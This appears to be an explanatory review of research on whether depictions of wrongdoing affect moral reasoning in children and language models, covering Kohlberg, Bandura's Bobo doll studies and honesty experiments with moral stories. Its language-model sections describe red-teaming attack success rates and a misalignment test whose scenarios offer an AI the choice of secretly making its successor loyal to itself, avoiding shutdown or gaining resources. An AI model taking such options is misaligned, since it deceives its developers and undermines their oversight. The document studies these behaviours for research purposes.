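# Does exposure to depicted wrongdoing help or harm moral reasoning? Evidence from people and language models

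## What counts as depicted wrongdoing, and how its effects are measured

Depicted wrongdoing is a harmful or dishonest act shown in a story, film, game, lesson or document, rather than one the learner commits. Children often encounter it, for example in fairy tales about liars and thieves or history lessons about massacres. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, encounter far more of it because their developers train them on billions of words of text from the internet. Parents, teachers and developers can remove such depictions, leave them in, or present them with commentary, whether the material is a violent film, a chapter on slavery or web text.

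People who favour removing depictions of wrongdoing expect learners to copy what they see. Their opponents expect a learner who has never seen wrongdoing to be bad at recognising it or saying why it is wrong. Psychologists have run experiments on the question since the 1960s, and AI researchers began studying it in the past few years. The experiments differ a great deal in what the learner saw and what the researchers measured afterwards, so two studies that seem to conflict may have tested different things.

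### Kinds of exposure

One short story can illustrate most of the distinctions in this section. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used it in interviews with children from the 1950s on, and Crain (1985) reprints it in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*. A woman is dying of cancer. A druggist charges $2,000 for a dose of a drug whose ingredients cost him $200. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, so he breaks into the shop and steals the drug.

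A storyteller must decide whether to show the theft and in how much detail. The story may then reward Heinz or punish him; a story in which the wrongdoer suffers for the wrong is a cautionary tale. A narrator or a parent may also explain why the theft was wrong and whom it hurt. Explanation differs from punishment, because a prison sentence shows that stealing is risky without showing what is bad about it. The story may be told from Heinz's viewpoint, which invites sympathy for him, or from the druggist's, which may not. The learner may only observe the theft or may also act, as when a video game player makes Heinz break into the shop. "Framing" here means whatever surrounds the act: its consequences, a narrator's comment, an explanation, a label or a discussion.

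A researcher who compares a violent film with a nature documentary changes several of these at once and cannot tell which one made the difference. Kohlberg's own version has almost no framing. It stops at the theft, and the interviewer asks whether the husband should have done that. The best-known instrument for measuring moral reasoning therefore consists of a brief depiction of wrongdoing followed by a discussion.

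### Kinds of outcome

Recognising wrongdoing means noticing that an act is harmful or dishonest, for instance that a flattering offer is a fraud. Moral judgement is the verdict that an act is right or wrong. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget asked children to compare a boy who broke fifteen cups while helping his mother with a boy who broke one while stealing cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he broke more cups, while children over about ten judged by motive. Moral reasoning covers the reasons someone gives for a verdict and how good those reasons are. Empathy is sharing or understanding what another person feels, and a swindler may be good at understanding a victim's feelings. Behaviour is what the learner does afterwards.

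These outcomes can diverge. For example, a film might teach a child both to spot a con and to run one. Moral reasoning and behaviour are also only loosely related. Crain cites psychologist Augusto Blasi's review of 75 studies, which found an overall link between moral thought and action, though Blasi thought other variables were needed to explain it.

### Kohlberg's stages and the Defining Issues Test

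Kohlberg began with 72 boys in Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16, and sorted their reasons into six stages. At stage 1, a child says that stealing is bad because Heinz will get punished. At stage 2, the child weighs Heinz's interests, such as his need for a wife to look after the children, against his years in prison. At stage 3, common from the early teens, respondents emphasise good motives, saying that Heinz loved his wife and the druggist was greedy. A stage 4 respondent may sympathise but asks what would happen to society if everyone with a good motive broke the law. At stage 5, people see laws as agreements that serve basic rights, and put the wife's right to live above the druggist's property. Kohlberg defined stage 6 as reasoning from universal principles of justice, applied impartially to everyone involved. He found nobody who reasoned that way consistently, concluded that his dilemmas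 could not distinguish it from stage 5, and removed it from his scoring manual.

The verdict itself doesn't count toward the score. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both condemn the theft because it is against the law, and the interviewer has to ask further questions to find out that the adult has an idea of what laws are for.

The main criticism is that the scale treats one moral philosophy as the highest stage of moral development. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* recounts that philosophers objected when Kohlberg's data appeared to vindicate Kant and refute his rivals. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that the scoring favoured abstract principle over care for particular people, and so favoured boys. The same problem arises across cultures. According to Crain, adults in isolated villages rarely score above stage 3. Kohlberg attributed this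 to care and empathy working well enough in face-to-face life that nothing there pushes people to think further. That may be true, but it assumes that reasoning about law and rights is an advance on reasoning about care, which is the point in dispute.

Another objection concerns the method. Landy and Kupfer (2023), in *Appraisal processes in moral judgment*, summarise the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick feelings such as disgust drive moral judgements, and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. If Haidt is right, a film could change what viewers condemn without changing the quality of their reasons.

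The Defining Issues Test (DIT), which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s, uses a questionnaire instead of an interview. The respondent reads a dilemma such as Heinz's and twelve short considerations phrased as questions, rates each consideration for importance, and ranks the top four. The considerations include whether the community's laws will be upheld and whether a loving husband would naturally steal. Respondents score higher when they give more weight to items that reflect the reasoning of Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) defend this format by arguing that people report the products of their thinking much better than the process, and that recognising a good argument is easier than composing one. The test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old, so it is unsuitable for young children.

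Critics of the DIT say that it measures political outlook as well as moral development. Rest and colleagues report that scores typically correlate with political attitudes at between 0.40 and 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They reply that height and weight are also correlated but aren't the same thing, and that DIT scores still predict other outcomes after accounting for political attitudes. This reply is fair, though Rest designed the test and so has an interest in defending it. A course could still raise scores partly by making students more liberal, which matters for the classroom trials that use these measures.

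### How big is an effect, and can it be trusted?

Studies measure effects on different scales, such as an empathy questionnaire or a count of punches, so researchers convert their results into standard units. Lakens (2013) describes the usual ones in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Squaring a correlation r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is between 16 and 42 per cent for the DIT and political attitudes. An odds ratio compares the odds of a yes-or-no outcome in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference.

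A meta-analysis (a study that pools many earlier ones) found an average effect of g = 0.14 for experiments on reading fiction. An effect of this size would occur if unexposed people averaged 50 on a test, exposed people averaged 51.4, and the standard deviation in both groups was 10, because 1.4 / 10 = 0.14. If we draw one person at random from each group, the exposed person will score 1.4 points higher on average, and the difference between the two scores will have a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1. Dividing 1.4 by 14.1 gives 0.099. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the exposed person scores higher is Φ(0.099), or about 54 per cent, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The chance would be 50 per cent with no effect and 71 per cent with d = 0.8, which by convention counts as large.

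Nobody in a classroom would notice the difference between fifty-four and fifty. But Lakens warns against reading the conventional labels for effect sizes rigidly, and points out that an intervention with d = 0.1 would be well worth having if it reliably reduced suicides.

Publication bias also distorts small effects the most. Journals and authors prefer statistically significant results, so many null results go unpublished. In an experiment with 20 people in each group, a difference passes the usual significance test only if the observed d is at least about 0.64. If the true effect is 0.14, any published study of that size with a significant result in the right direction overstates it more than fourfold. A meta-analysis that averages such studies overstates the effect too. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 requires roughly 800 people in each group, and few of the classic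 experiments came close to that.

A study's design affects what researchers can conclude about cause. A correlational study can show whether children who watch more violence are also more aggressive, but not why. The films may make them aggressive, aggressive children may choose violent films, or something at home may explain both. Experiments use random assignment to separate these explanations, but they usually involve brief exposure and a test soon afterwards, because no ethics board would let researchers assign children to watch cruelty for years. Longitudinal studies follow the same people for years, so researchers can see what came first and how individuals change, but families, not researchers, still choose what the children watch.

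Kohlberg's findings changed with his study design and scoring. At first he mostly compared children of different ages, which could not show that individual children move through the stages in order. When two longitudinal studies found that some teenagers returned to earlier stages, he revised the scoring. Under the new manual, 51 boys followed for 20 years skipped no stages and only about 6 per cent regressed. The new manual also moved the age at which stage 4 becomes dominant from 16 to the twenties and thirties.

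### How a language model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. During this procedure, only the text itself marks a passage as admirable or shameful. Midtraining continues in the same way for a shorter time on selected material. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, typically using example conversations and pairs of answers with one marked as better. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

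*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much data each stage of training uses. It describes models, small by present standards, that were trained from scratch to study the effect of text about AI. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens, midtraining used 50 billion, and post-training used 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers.

A developer has the same three options as a parent: filter out documents that depict wrongdoing before pretraining, leave them in, or add and rewrite documents so that they comment on it. Observing is harder to separate from acting in a model, because a model learns from a story by predicting its words, including the thief's lines. A major advantage of studying models rather than children is that a researcher can train two copies on texts that differ only in the depictions of interest. But each of Tice and colleagues'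 training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so researchers do few such runs. The error bars on Tice and colleagues' main results show variation across eight ways of presenting the test questions, not across repeated training runs.

### Attack success rate and misalignment rate

Experiments on models often report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The measure comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, and a person or a program has to decide what counts as success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two models, and the resulting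 rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. One evaluator rated the first model as clearly safer, another slightly favoured the second, and a human annotator saw little difference.

Some of the disagreement between evaluators was plain error, as when one flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some arose because it is unclear what counts as a successful attack. If a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, it has done roughly what it was told but harmed nobody. Small differences in attack success rate between studies that used different evaluators therefore mean very little.

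The misalignment rate is the share of test scenarios in which a model chooses the action its developers consider wrong. Tice and colleagues use 4,174 scenarios with two options each, so random picking would score 50 per cent. In one, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The wrong option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The model reads a description of the situation and picks an option, so the rate measures how it expects an AI assistant to behave, which is closer to a stated intention than to conduct.

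Neither number directly measures moral reasoning. A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb because the request contains the word "bomb", or fail to explain because it never learned how. A choice between two options does not show the reasons behind it.

Asking a model for its reasons is not a conclusive test of its moral reasoning either. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the Heinz dilemma and five others to 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, then had another language model sort the answers into Kohlberg's stages. It placed 86 per cent of them in stages 5 and 6, the two highest, compared with roughly 20 per cent in the human figures they cite. They suspect that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners.

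Parts of their case are weak. Almost a third of the answers were scored as stage 6, which Kohlberg had concluded his dilemmas could not distinguish from stage 5. They also treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign that the models aren't reasoning, but Kohlberg expected people to be fairly consistent too, and found them at their dominant stage about two-thirds of the time. Their stronger evidence is that several models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, argued in the language of stages 5 and 6 and then chose actions that fit stage 3 or 4, though most models' arguments and choices broadly agreed. Kohlberg had warned against placing people at stage 5 because of their vocabulary, which a language model could easily have learned from its training text.

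## Filmed aggression, rewarded and punished: Bandura's Bobo doll experiments

A Bobo doll is a large inflatable clown that rocks upright again after a blow. In the early 1960s the psychologist Albert Bandura and his colleagues at Stanford University used one to test whether young children copy violence they have only watched. Many learning theorists of the time thought that a learner had to perform an act and be rewarded for it. Even Miller and Dollard's 1941 theory of imitation required this, according to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso. Bandura proposed observational learning instead, in which watching is enough. His experiments measured behaviour by having observers count how often children hit, kicked and shouted at things in a playroom.

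### The 1961 experiment

Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, studied 72 children from Stanford's nursery school, half of them girls, with an average age of four years and four months. A teacher and the experimenter rated how aggressive many of the children usually were, with close agreement. The researchers grouped children with similar ratings in threes and randomly assigned one from each group to watch an aggressive adult, one to watch a quiet adult, and one to a control group that watched nobody.

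The child sat in one corner making potato prints while the adult sat in another corner with a construction set. The quiet adult played with the set for ten minutes. The aggressive adult played with it for about a minute, then turned to a five-foot Bobo doll. This adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, shouting things like "Sock him in the nose". Bandura and colleagues chose these acts because children rarely invent them, so a child who later repeated them had probably learned them from the adult.

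Next, the experimenter let every child play with some attractive toys for about two minutes, then said she was saving them for other children. She did this to annoy all the children slightly, because the researchers thought that watching aggression might itself weaken the urge to be aggressive, and that self-restraint would be visible only in a child with some reason to lash out. The child then spent 20 minutes in another room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet and dart guns, as well as crayons, a tea set and farm animals. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded what the child did in each of 240 five-second intervals. The table shows the average number of intervals for each kind of act, with boys and girls combined.

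| Act | Saw aggressive adult | Saw quiet adult | Saw nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied physical attacks on the doll | 12.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Copied aggressive phrases | 8.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Hit other objects with the mallet | 20.0 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Punched or slapped the doll | 13.4 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Other physical or verbal aggression | 20.7 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| Aggressive play with guns | 7.4 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

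All but two of the 24 children who saw the aggressive adult copied some of the unusual acts, while about 70 per cent of the other children never did. The copied attacks took up roughly one of the twenty minutes. Ordinary punching and gun play were no more common among these children than among those who had seen no adult. For other aggression, the only clear difference was between the children who saw the aggressive adult and those who saw the quiet one. The experiment is strong evidence that children copied particular acts, but much weaker evidence that watching made them more aggressive in general.

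Boys copied more physical attacks than girls did, especially after watching a man (an average of 25.8 intervals against 7.2), though each average comes from only six children. Children hit fewer things with the mallet if they had watched a quiet adult than if they had watched nobody. Those who had watched the quiet adult also spent more than twice as long sitting without touching a toy as children in the aggressive condition, so some of their good behaviour was inactivity.

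### Live, filmed and cartoon aggression

In 1963 Bandura, Ross and Ross extended the comparison to films with a study of 96 children. One group watched a live adult attack the doll, another watched a film of an adult attacking it, and a third watched a cartoon cat do the same. All three groups were afterwards more aggressive, by similar amounts, than children who had watched nothing. The figures for the unexposed children came from the 1961 experiment, so that comparison is less reliable than one with a new, randomly assigned control group.

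Children copied the cartoon cat's particular acts less than the live adult's, but the cartoon raised their total aggression about as much. In a passage that the online course provider Alison reprints, Bandura called the cartoon "a somewhat weaker teacher but an equally effective disinhibitor". A disinhibitor loosens a restraint on things the child already knows how to do. In his narration to a film of the experiments, transcribed in Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, Bandura adds that children who had watched the aggression were more drawn to guns, which the adult had never used. That would also be disinhibition, but the 1961 experiment had found no such effect.

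The 1963 results also counted against catharsis, the old idea that watching others vent their aggression drains one's own.

### What happens when the aggressor is punished

The adults in these experiments faced no consequences, good or bad, for attacking the doll, whereas villains in stories usually do. In another experiment published in 1963, Bandura and the same colleagues randomly assigned 80 nursery-school children to four groups. Two groups watched a five-minute television programme in which a man behaved aggressively towards another man in a playroom. The aggressor won in one group's version and was severely punished in the other's. The third group saw the two men play energetically without aggression, and the fourth saw no programme. Children copied the aggressor more when he won than when he was punished. Psychologists call these effects vicarious reward and vicarious punishment,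 because the consequences fall on someone other than the learner.

The result had two possible explanations. The children who saw the punishment might have learned less, for instance because the ending upset or distracted them, or they might have learned just as much and chosen not to show it. Bandura designed his 1965 experiment to find out which was true.

Bandura showed 66 children a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll in unusual ways. Only the ending differed between groups. One group saw another adult praise the attacker and give him sweets, one saw the attacker scolded and hit, and the third saw no consequences. Each child then played alone for ten minutes in a room with a Bobo doll and other toys while observers counted the copied acts. Children who had seen the attacker punished copied fewer acts than the other two groups, which scored about the same. This difference was larger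 among girls than boys.

The experimenter then offered the children juice and stickers for each of the adult's acts they could reproduce, and the differences between the groups disappeared. According to Macmillan's *Imitating the Actions of Others*, nearly all the children could now do what they had seen, whichever ending they had watched. It includes photographs of a girl who did not copy the attack when left to herself but did once someone offered her a reward.

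Since a child cannot reproduce an unusual act on request without having learned it, the children who saw the punishment must have learned the attack from the film and held back during free play. This is the distinction between acquisition, or learning how to do something, and performance, or being disposed to do it. Bandura's explanation resembled Edward Tolman's account of rats that wandered a maze without reward and showed how well they knew it only when food appeared. (A language model can likewise keep a trait that it does not show by default.) Research on sport found the same pattern. In *Model Status as a Determinant of Observational Learning and Performance*, people who watched a high-status demonstrator performed better than people who watched a low-status one, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters offered an incentive.

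The 1965 finding of equal learning is a null result, and groups of about 22 children are too small to rule out a modest difference. The punished ending may have reduced learning somewhat, though it clearly did not prevent it. The adult offering juice was also asking for the behaviour as well as rewarding it. This doesn't affect the conclusion about learning, but it leaves unclear whether the children needed the reward or only the permission.

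This implies that punishing a story's villain doesn't stop the audience from learning his methods. A child who watches a burglar pick a lock and go to prison may learn as much about locks as a child who watches him get away. The prison scene makes the child less willing to try it, at least while the child expects a similar outcome. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* describes Ellie, a four-year-old who sees her sister scolded for playing with their mother's make-up and decides to leave it alone. Nothing in this account suggests that Ellie has learned why she should leave it alone, and she would probably play with it if nobody were around to scold her. Bandura's experiment did not test that case, because the children in it dropped their restraint for an adult who openly wanted them to.

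In the 1965 experiment, children who saw no consequences for the attacker copied the aggression about as much as those who saw the attacker praised, so a film need not glorify violence for children to imitate it. Bandura and colleagues had suggested in 1961 that an adult who behaves aggressively in front of a child may convey that aggression is allowed. Because every child in the 1965 experiment saw an attack, it can show that a punished villain is safer than an unpunished one, but not whether either is safer than no villain.

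### Objections and replications

The most common complaint is that a Bobo doll is a toy for hitting, so a child who hits it may be playing, and hurts nobody. Bandura replied that he was interested in the unusual acts, not in punching. The 1961 figures support that distinction, since punching was equally common among children who had seen no model. He also compared the doll to the targets used to test bomber crews, who practise on those rather than on San Francisco. The comparison holds for acquisition but not for performance, because a bombardier who hits a practice target has shown skill, not a willingness to bomb a city. Likewise, hitting a doll does not show whether a child would hit his brother. Later research on television and games examined aggression towards people.

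Another worry is that the children were doing what they thought the adults wanted. Psychologists call the cues that reveal a researcher's aims demand characteristics, and *The Game Within the Game* (2024) <br>

cites a recent meta-analysis in which their influence varied widely from study to study. *The Game Within the Game* concerns video game experiments with older participants, but the cues in Bandura's playroom were hard to miss. An adult demonstrated what to do with a doll and a mallet, and a few minutes later the child found a doll and a mallet. In 1961 the experimenter also stayed in the room, because some children would not remain there alone.

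As precautions, Bandura and colleagues did not tell the children to watch the adult, held the test away from the main nursery building, and had the experimenter sit in a far corner doing paperwork. Even so, about a third of the children who saw the aggressive adult also repeated harmless remarks such as "He sure is a tough fella", which suggests they were copying the adult generally and not just the violence. Demand characteristics could explain the 1965 results too, since a child who sees a scolding learns what adults disapprove of. But a child who hits the doll to please an adult must still have learned how the adult hit it, so the objection again weakens the claim about performance more than the one about acquisition.

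The scoring in 1961 was also imperfect, because the man who played the male model scored all 72 sessions and knew which children had watched him. A second observer scored half of the sessions and agreed closely with him, but the children's unusual acts gave away which of them had seen the aggressive adult. In the 1963 experiment on reward and punishment, neither rater knew what the children had watched.

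Novelty probably made the imitation stronger. A frequently cited finding from 1990 is that children new to the Bobo doll were up to five times as likely to copy the adult as children who had met one before. Novelty cannot explain why randomly assigned groups differed, but the finding suggests that children would copy less with familiar toys at home. *An examination of individual susceptibility to the influence of aggressive film models* (Kniveton and Stephenson, 1973) reports exceptionally wide variation in how long children spent imitating a film, among both middle-class and working-class children. Kniveton and Stephenson suspected that children with few interests of their own were the most susceptible.

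Bandura tested children within minutes of the film, so his experiments could not show whether the effect lasts. In *The Effect of Rehearsal Delay on Long-Term Imitation of Filmed Aggression*, Kniveton (1973) let children play immediately after a film, a day later or a week later. He brought them all back after another week and again after four to five months. He expected the delay to reduce imitation, but the film influenced their play whatever the delay. At the last visit, how well children remembered the film was unrelated to how much they imitated it, which fits Bandura's distinction between learning a behaviour and performing it. However, the children returned to the same play situation each time, so the study provides little evidence about their behaviour elsewhere.

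*Albert Bandura's experiments on aggression modeling in children* (Galanaki and Malafantis, 2022) argues that strange rooms, powerful adults and deliberate frustration made the children anxious, and that they copied the aggressor to feel less threatened. Galanaki and Malafantis concede that no research data support this interpretation, and some of the children's remarks in 1961, such as "I want to sock like Al", sound more like admiration than fear. Their point about frustration is harder to dismiss, because watching aggression may matter less to a child who isn't already annoyed. But frustration cannot explain the differences between groups, since the experimenter frustrated all the children.

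Other researchers have also found that children imitate aggression. Kniveton (1986), in *Peer models and classroom violence*, found that five-year-old boys who watched two aggressive models showed a wider range of aggressive acts and spent more time on them. A master's thesis at Emporia State University, *The Effects of Verbal Warning on Imitated Aggression*, found that children copied an aggressive model, but did so less when given a spoken warning against it. The warning seemed to work better for children at higher levels of cognitive development, though this trend was not statistically significant. If the main result holds up, an adult can reduce imitation with a brief warning, without the model having to be punished.

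### Did the children think it was wrong?

None of the playroom scores measured moral judgement or reasoning. The children may not have seen attacking a doll as wrong, since a doll cannot be hurt. Some of their remarks in 1961 suggest that they were judging the adults by how men and women should behave. One child objected to the aggressive woman because "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies", and another praised the man as a good fighter, like Daddy, but neither mentioned harm.

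The 1963 experiment with the two men came closer to moral reasoning, because the aggression had a human target and the researchers afterwards asked the children about the characters and which one they would rather be like. But that last question is about preference, and a child might want to be the man who wins while still thinking him cruel.

Imitation scores also don't show why some children held back after seeing the attacker punished in Bandura's 1965 experiment. One child may have decided that hitting is unkind, while another may have feared a scolding, but both would have received the same low score. The second child's reason would belong to stage 1 on Kohlberg's scale. Bandura would have had to ask the children why they left the doll alone to distinguish between these reasons.

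## Cautionary tales: Pinocchio, George Washington and children's lying

Parents and teachers told children stories about punished wrongdoers long before Bandura showed them such characters on film. Pinocchio's nose grows whenever he lies. The boy who cried wolf lies so often that nobody believes him when a wolf comes, and it eats him and his sheep. Some parents also lie to their children to discourage lying. Butean (2020), in *Deception and attitudes toward deception*, asked 59 Romanian parents which lies they told to make their young children behave. The most common was that a liar's nose grows like Pinocchio's, which 78 per cent admitted to telling.

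Experiments on these cautionary tales mostly measured whether children who had just broken a rule admitted it after hearing the story. A few also asked children to judge lies, but none tested the quality of their moral reasoning.

### The peeking experiment

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first such experiment, with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed what toy was on it from its sound, such as a quack for a duck. The experimenter then put out a toy whose music gave no clue to what it was, told the child not to turn round, and left for a minute to fetch a storybook. Hidden cameras showed that 198 children peeked, including 88 per cent of the three-year-olds and 68 per cent of the seven-year-olds.

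The experimenter, who did not know whether the child had peeked, came back, covered the toy and read the child one of four short picture books. Eighty-six children heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", a control story unrelated to lying. Sixty heard "Pinocchio", 62 heard "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", and the other 60 heard the legend of George Washington, in which he cuts down his father's cherry tree as a boy and his father praises his honesty when he admits it. The experimenter then asked whether it is OK to tell lies, asked the child to tell the truth, and finally asked whether the child had peeked.

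Of the three moral stories, only the Washington story made a significant difference compared with the control. Its odds ratio for confessing was 3.13, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.42 to 6.92. Lee and colleagues had expected all three stories to help. They thought the wolf story would work best on older children, who understand that death is final, and that Pinocchio's humiliation would work at any age.

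In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report that half of the children who had peeked confessed after hearing the Washington story and half lied, while about 30 per cent confessed after the control. The odds of confessing were therefore 1 and 0.43, a ratio of about 2.3. The published odds ratio is higher and comes from a statistical model that also takes age into account, but it does not mean that three times as many children confessed. Lee and colleagues put the fall in lying at about 18 per cent and called the effect modest.

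### Was it the praise?

To find out why the Washington story worked, Lee and colleagues read 60 more children an altered version in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is disappointed. These children did not confess significantly more often than the control children from the first experiment. The researchers concluded that praising honesty works better than stressing the negative consequences of lying.

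That conclusion requires comparing the original Washington story directly with Pinocchio, the wolf and the altered version, but they reported only how each story compared with the control. One story can differ significantly from the control while another does not, even if the two stories do not differ significantly from each other. Only about 45 peekers heard each moral story. If 30 per cent of the control group confessed, a story would have had to raise that rate by about 15 to 20 percentage points to pass the usual significance test, so the test would probably have missed an effect half the size of Washington's.

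Publicity for the study blurred this point. *The moral of the story?*, a University of Toronto press release, describes the Washington group as three times more likely to tell the truth than children who heard "other stories". Madhusoodanan (2014), in *How George Washington Can Inspire Honesty In Kids*, similarly compared the Washington group with children who heard the tales of punished liars.

The experimenter's instructions also differed between the groups. She asked children who had heard the original Washington story to "be like George Washington in the story" and tell the truth, but told the others that she didn't want them to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. Only the first instruction gave children someone to copy. Lee and colleagues acknowledged that the story might not work without the instruction.

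The altered story doesn't resolve this. Lee and colleagues describe the procedure as identical to the original Washington condition apart from the story. Taken literally, this means the experimenter asked children to be like a George who had just lied to his father. If she instead told them not to be like him, the instruction changed along with the ending. The researchers also recruited these 60 children separately, instead of randomly assigning children to the two versions at the same time.

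The result doesn't support keeping wrongdoing out of stories, because Washington also does wrong. He destroys his father's tree, then confesses and wins approval. His situation is also much closer than Pinocchio's to that of the child, who has just broken a rule and is about to face an adult's question. The Washington story therefore shows the child what to do next, whereas the other two stories focus on what happens to liars.

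Lee and colleagues' finding that stories about punished liars didn't reduce children's lying is compatible with Bandura's finding that vicarious punishment reduces imitation. Bandura compared a punished attacker with one who got away with the same attack, while Lee and colleagues compared stories about punished liars with "The Tortoise and the Hare". None of their groups heard about a liar who prospered. "Pinocchio" may well discourage lying more than a story about a successful liar would, even if it does so no better than "The Tortoise and the Hare".

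### Replications in other countries and at other ages

Talwar and two colleagues compared positive and negative stories in *Promoting Honesty* (2015), an experiment on lying to protect someone else. They read children a positive story about the benefits of honesty, a negative story about the bad consequences of lying, or an unrelated story, and then questioned them about an accidental wrongdoing. Most children at first left the event out of their answers. When the interviewer asked directly, children who had heard the positive story told the truth more often than either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

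Sai and colleagues compared the stories in China with 108 children aged five and six, all of whom had peeked. They also dropped the instruction to be like the hero. In the positive story, a boy called Guo Moruo confesses to picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praises his honesty. In the negative story, Sima Guang falsely tells his father that he has found an easier way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him for lying. Of the 36 children in each group, 13 confessed after the positive story, five after the negative one, and three after a story about practising swordsmanship.

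The odds of confessing were 3.51 times as high after the positive story as after the negative one, but the confidence interval runs from 1.09 to 11.2. If one fewer child had confessed after the positive story, the difference would not have been significant. The two boys' misdeeds also differed. Guo broke a rule and admitted it, as the experimenter hoped the children would, while Sima took credit for a discovery he hadn't made.

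Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, found the opposite about instructions. They tested 383 children aged three to six, and positive stories increased confessions only when the experimenter encouraged the children to be like the protagonist. Age may explain the conflict. Sai and colleagues left out three-year-olds because many had not understood the stories in a pilot study, and younger children may need an adult to connect the story to their own situation. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

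The clearest failure to replicate comes from Romania. Butean and her colleagues tested 296 children aged three to six with the cherry tree story and its altered version. They replaced Washington with a prince but kept the original instructions. Of the 222 peekers whose answers they could score, 49 per cent confessed, and the story they heard made no detectable difference to whether they did (p = 0.87). The experiment averaged 74 peekers per story, more than the Canadian one, so the null result is hard to attribute to chance. Sai and colleagues suggest that an imaginary prince may be less effective than a real person. That explanation seems weak, since a Canadian four-year-old may know no more about George Washington than about a prince.

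Psychologist Xiao Pan Ding and three colleagues at the National University of Singapore used a better-matched control. They asked children not to look at a picture of an animal on a laptop, then read them a version of the Washington story. George cuts down the tree in every version, but in the control he never confesses, so the comparison isolates the effect of the confession and the reward for it. *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children's honesty?* (2025) reports that hearing a human George confess made three- and four-year-olds more honest than the control story did, but that the stories had no effect at ages five and six. The paper's explanation is that many of the older children confessed even after the control story.

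Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, extended the research to 160 Chinese children aged seven to eleven. They counted 79 per cent as honest after the Washington story and 43 per cent after the control. The wolf story had no significant effect. They read the altered Washington story to another 50 children, and it had no significant effect either, but 60 per cent of that group were honest (p = 0.076), which looks more like a smaller effect than no effect.

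These percentages are less informative than they seem, because Liang and colleagues counted children who never peeked as honest. The children decided whether to peek before they heard any story, so a group that happened to have fewer peekers would look more honest whatever the experimenter read to it. They also report the control group's honesty as 43 per cent in one comparison and 28 per cent in another. They found no effect at age eleven, but seven of the eight control children of that age were already honest, which left almost no room for improvement.

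Stories in which a wrongdoer confesses and wins approval probably make some children more likely to confess, at least for a few minutes. None of these experiments found a significant benefit from stories in which a liar is punished. (Researchers who train language models on stories about AI have found a similar asymmetry.) The evidence that positive stories work better than negative ones is weaker than the evidence that they work better than neutral ones. Lee and colleagues and Sai and colleagues both note that they tested only the immediate effect.

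### Knowing that lying is wrong

A tale about the evils of lying may fail because children already believe that lying is bad. Butean read short scenarios to 59 children aged four to six, such as one about a girl who falsely tells her father that she has brushed her teeth. Ninety-seven per cent of the children rated lying as bad. Yet in her peeking experiment with a different group, half of the children who peeked lied. In *Promoting Honesty*, the children who lied understood truth and lies better than those who didn't. Age may partly explain this, since older children understood the concepts better and kept up their lies more successfully.

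Children may be much less sure than their parents think that it is safe to confess. Butean asked what a mother would do if her child dropped a glass of water on the carpet and told her. Three-quarters of the children expected something unpleasant, usually punishment, but only 31 per cent of parents thought their child would expect that. If children fear punishment either way, the version in which George loses his axe gives them a reason to avoid being caught lying, but it doesn't assure them that confessing would turn out better. The original story does offer that assurance, because George's father is pleased that he confessed.

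Butean's data count against this explanation, since the consequences children expected in the carpet scenario did not predict whether they lied about peeking. However, those expectations were measured with a single question about a mother, while the person who asked about the toy was a researcher.

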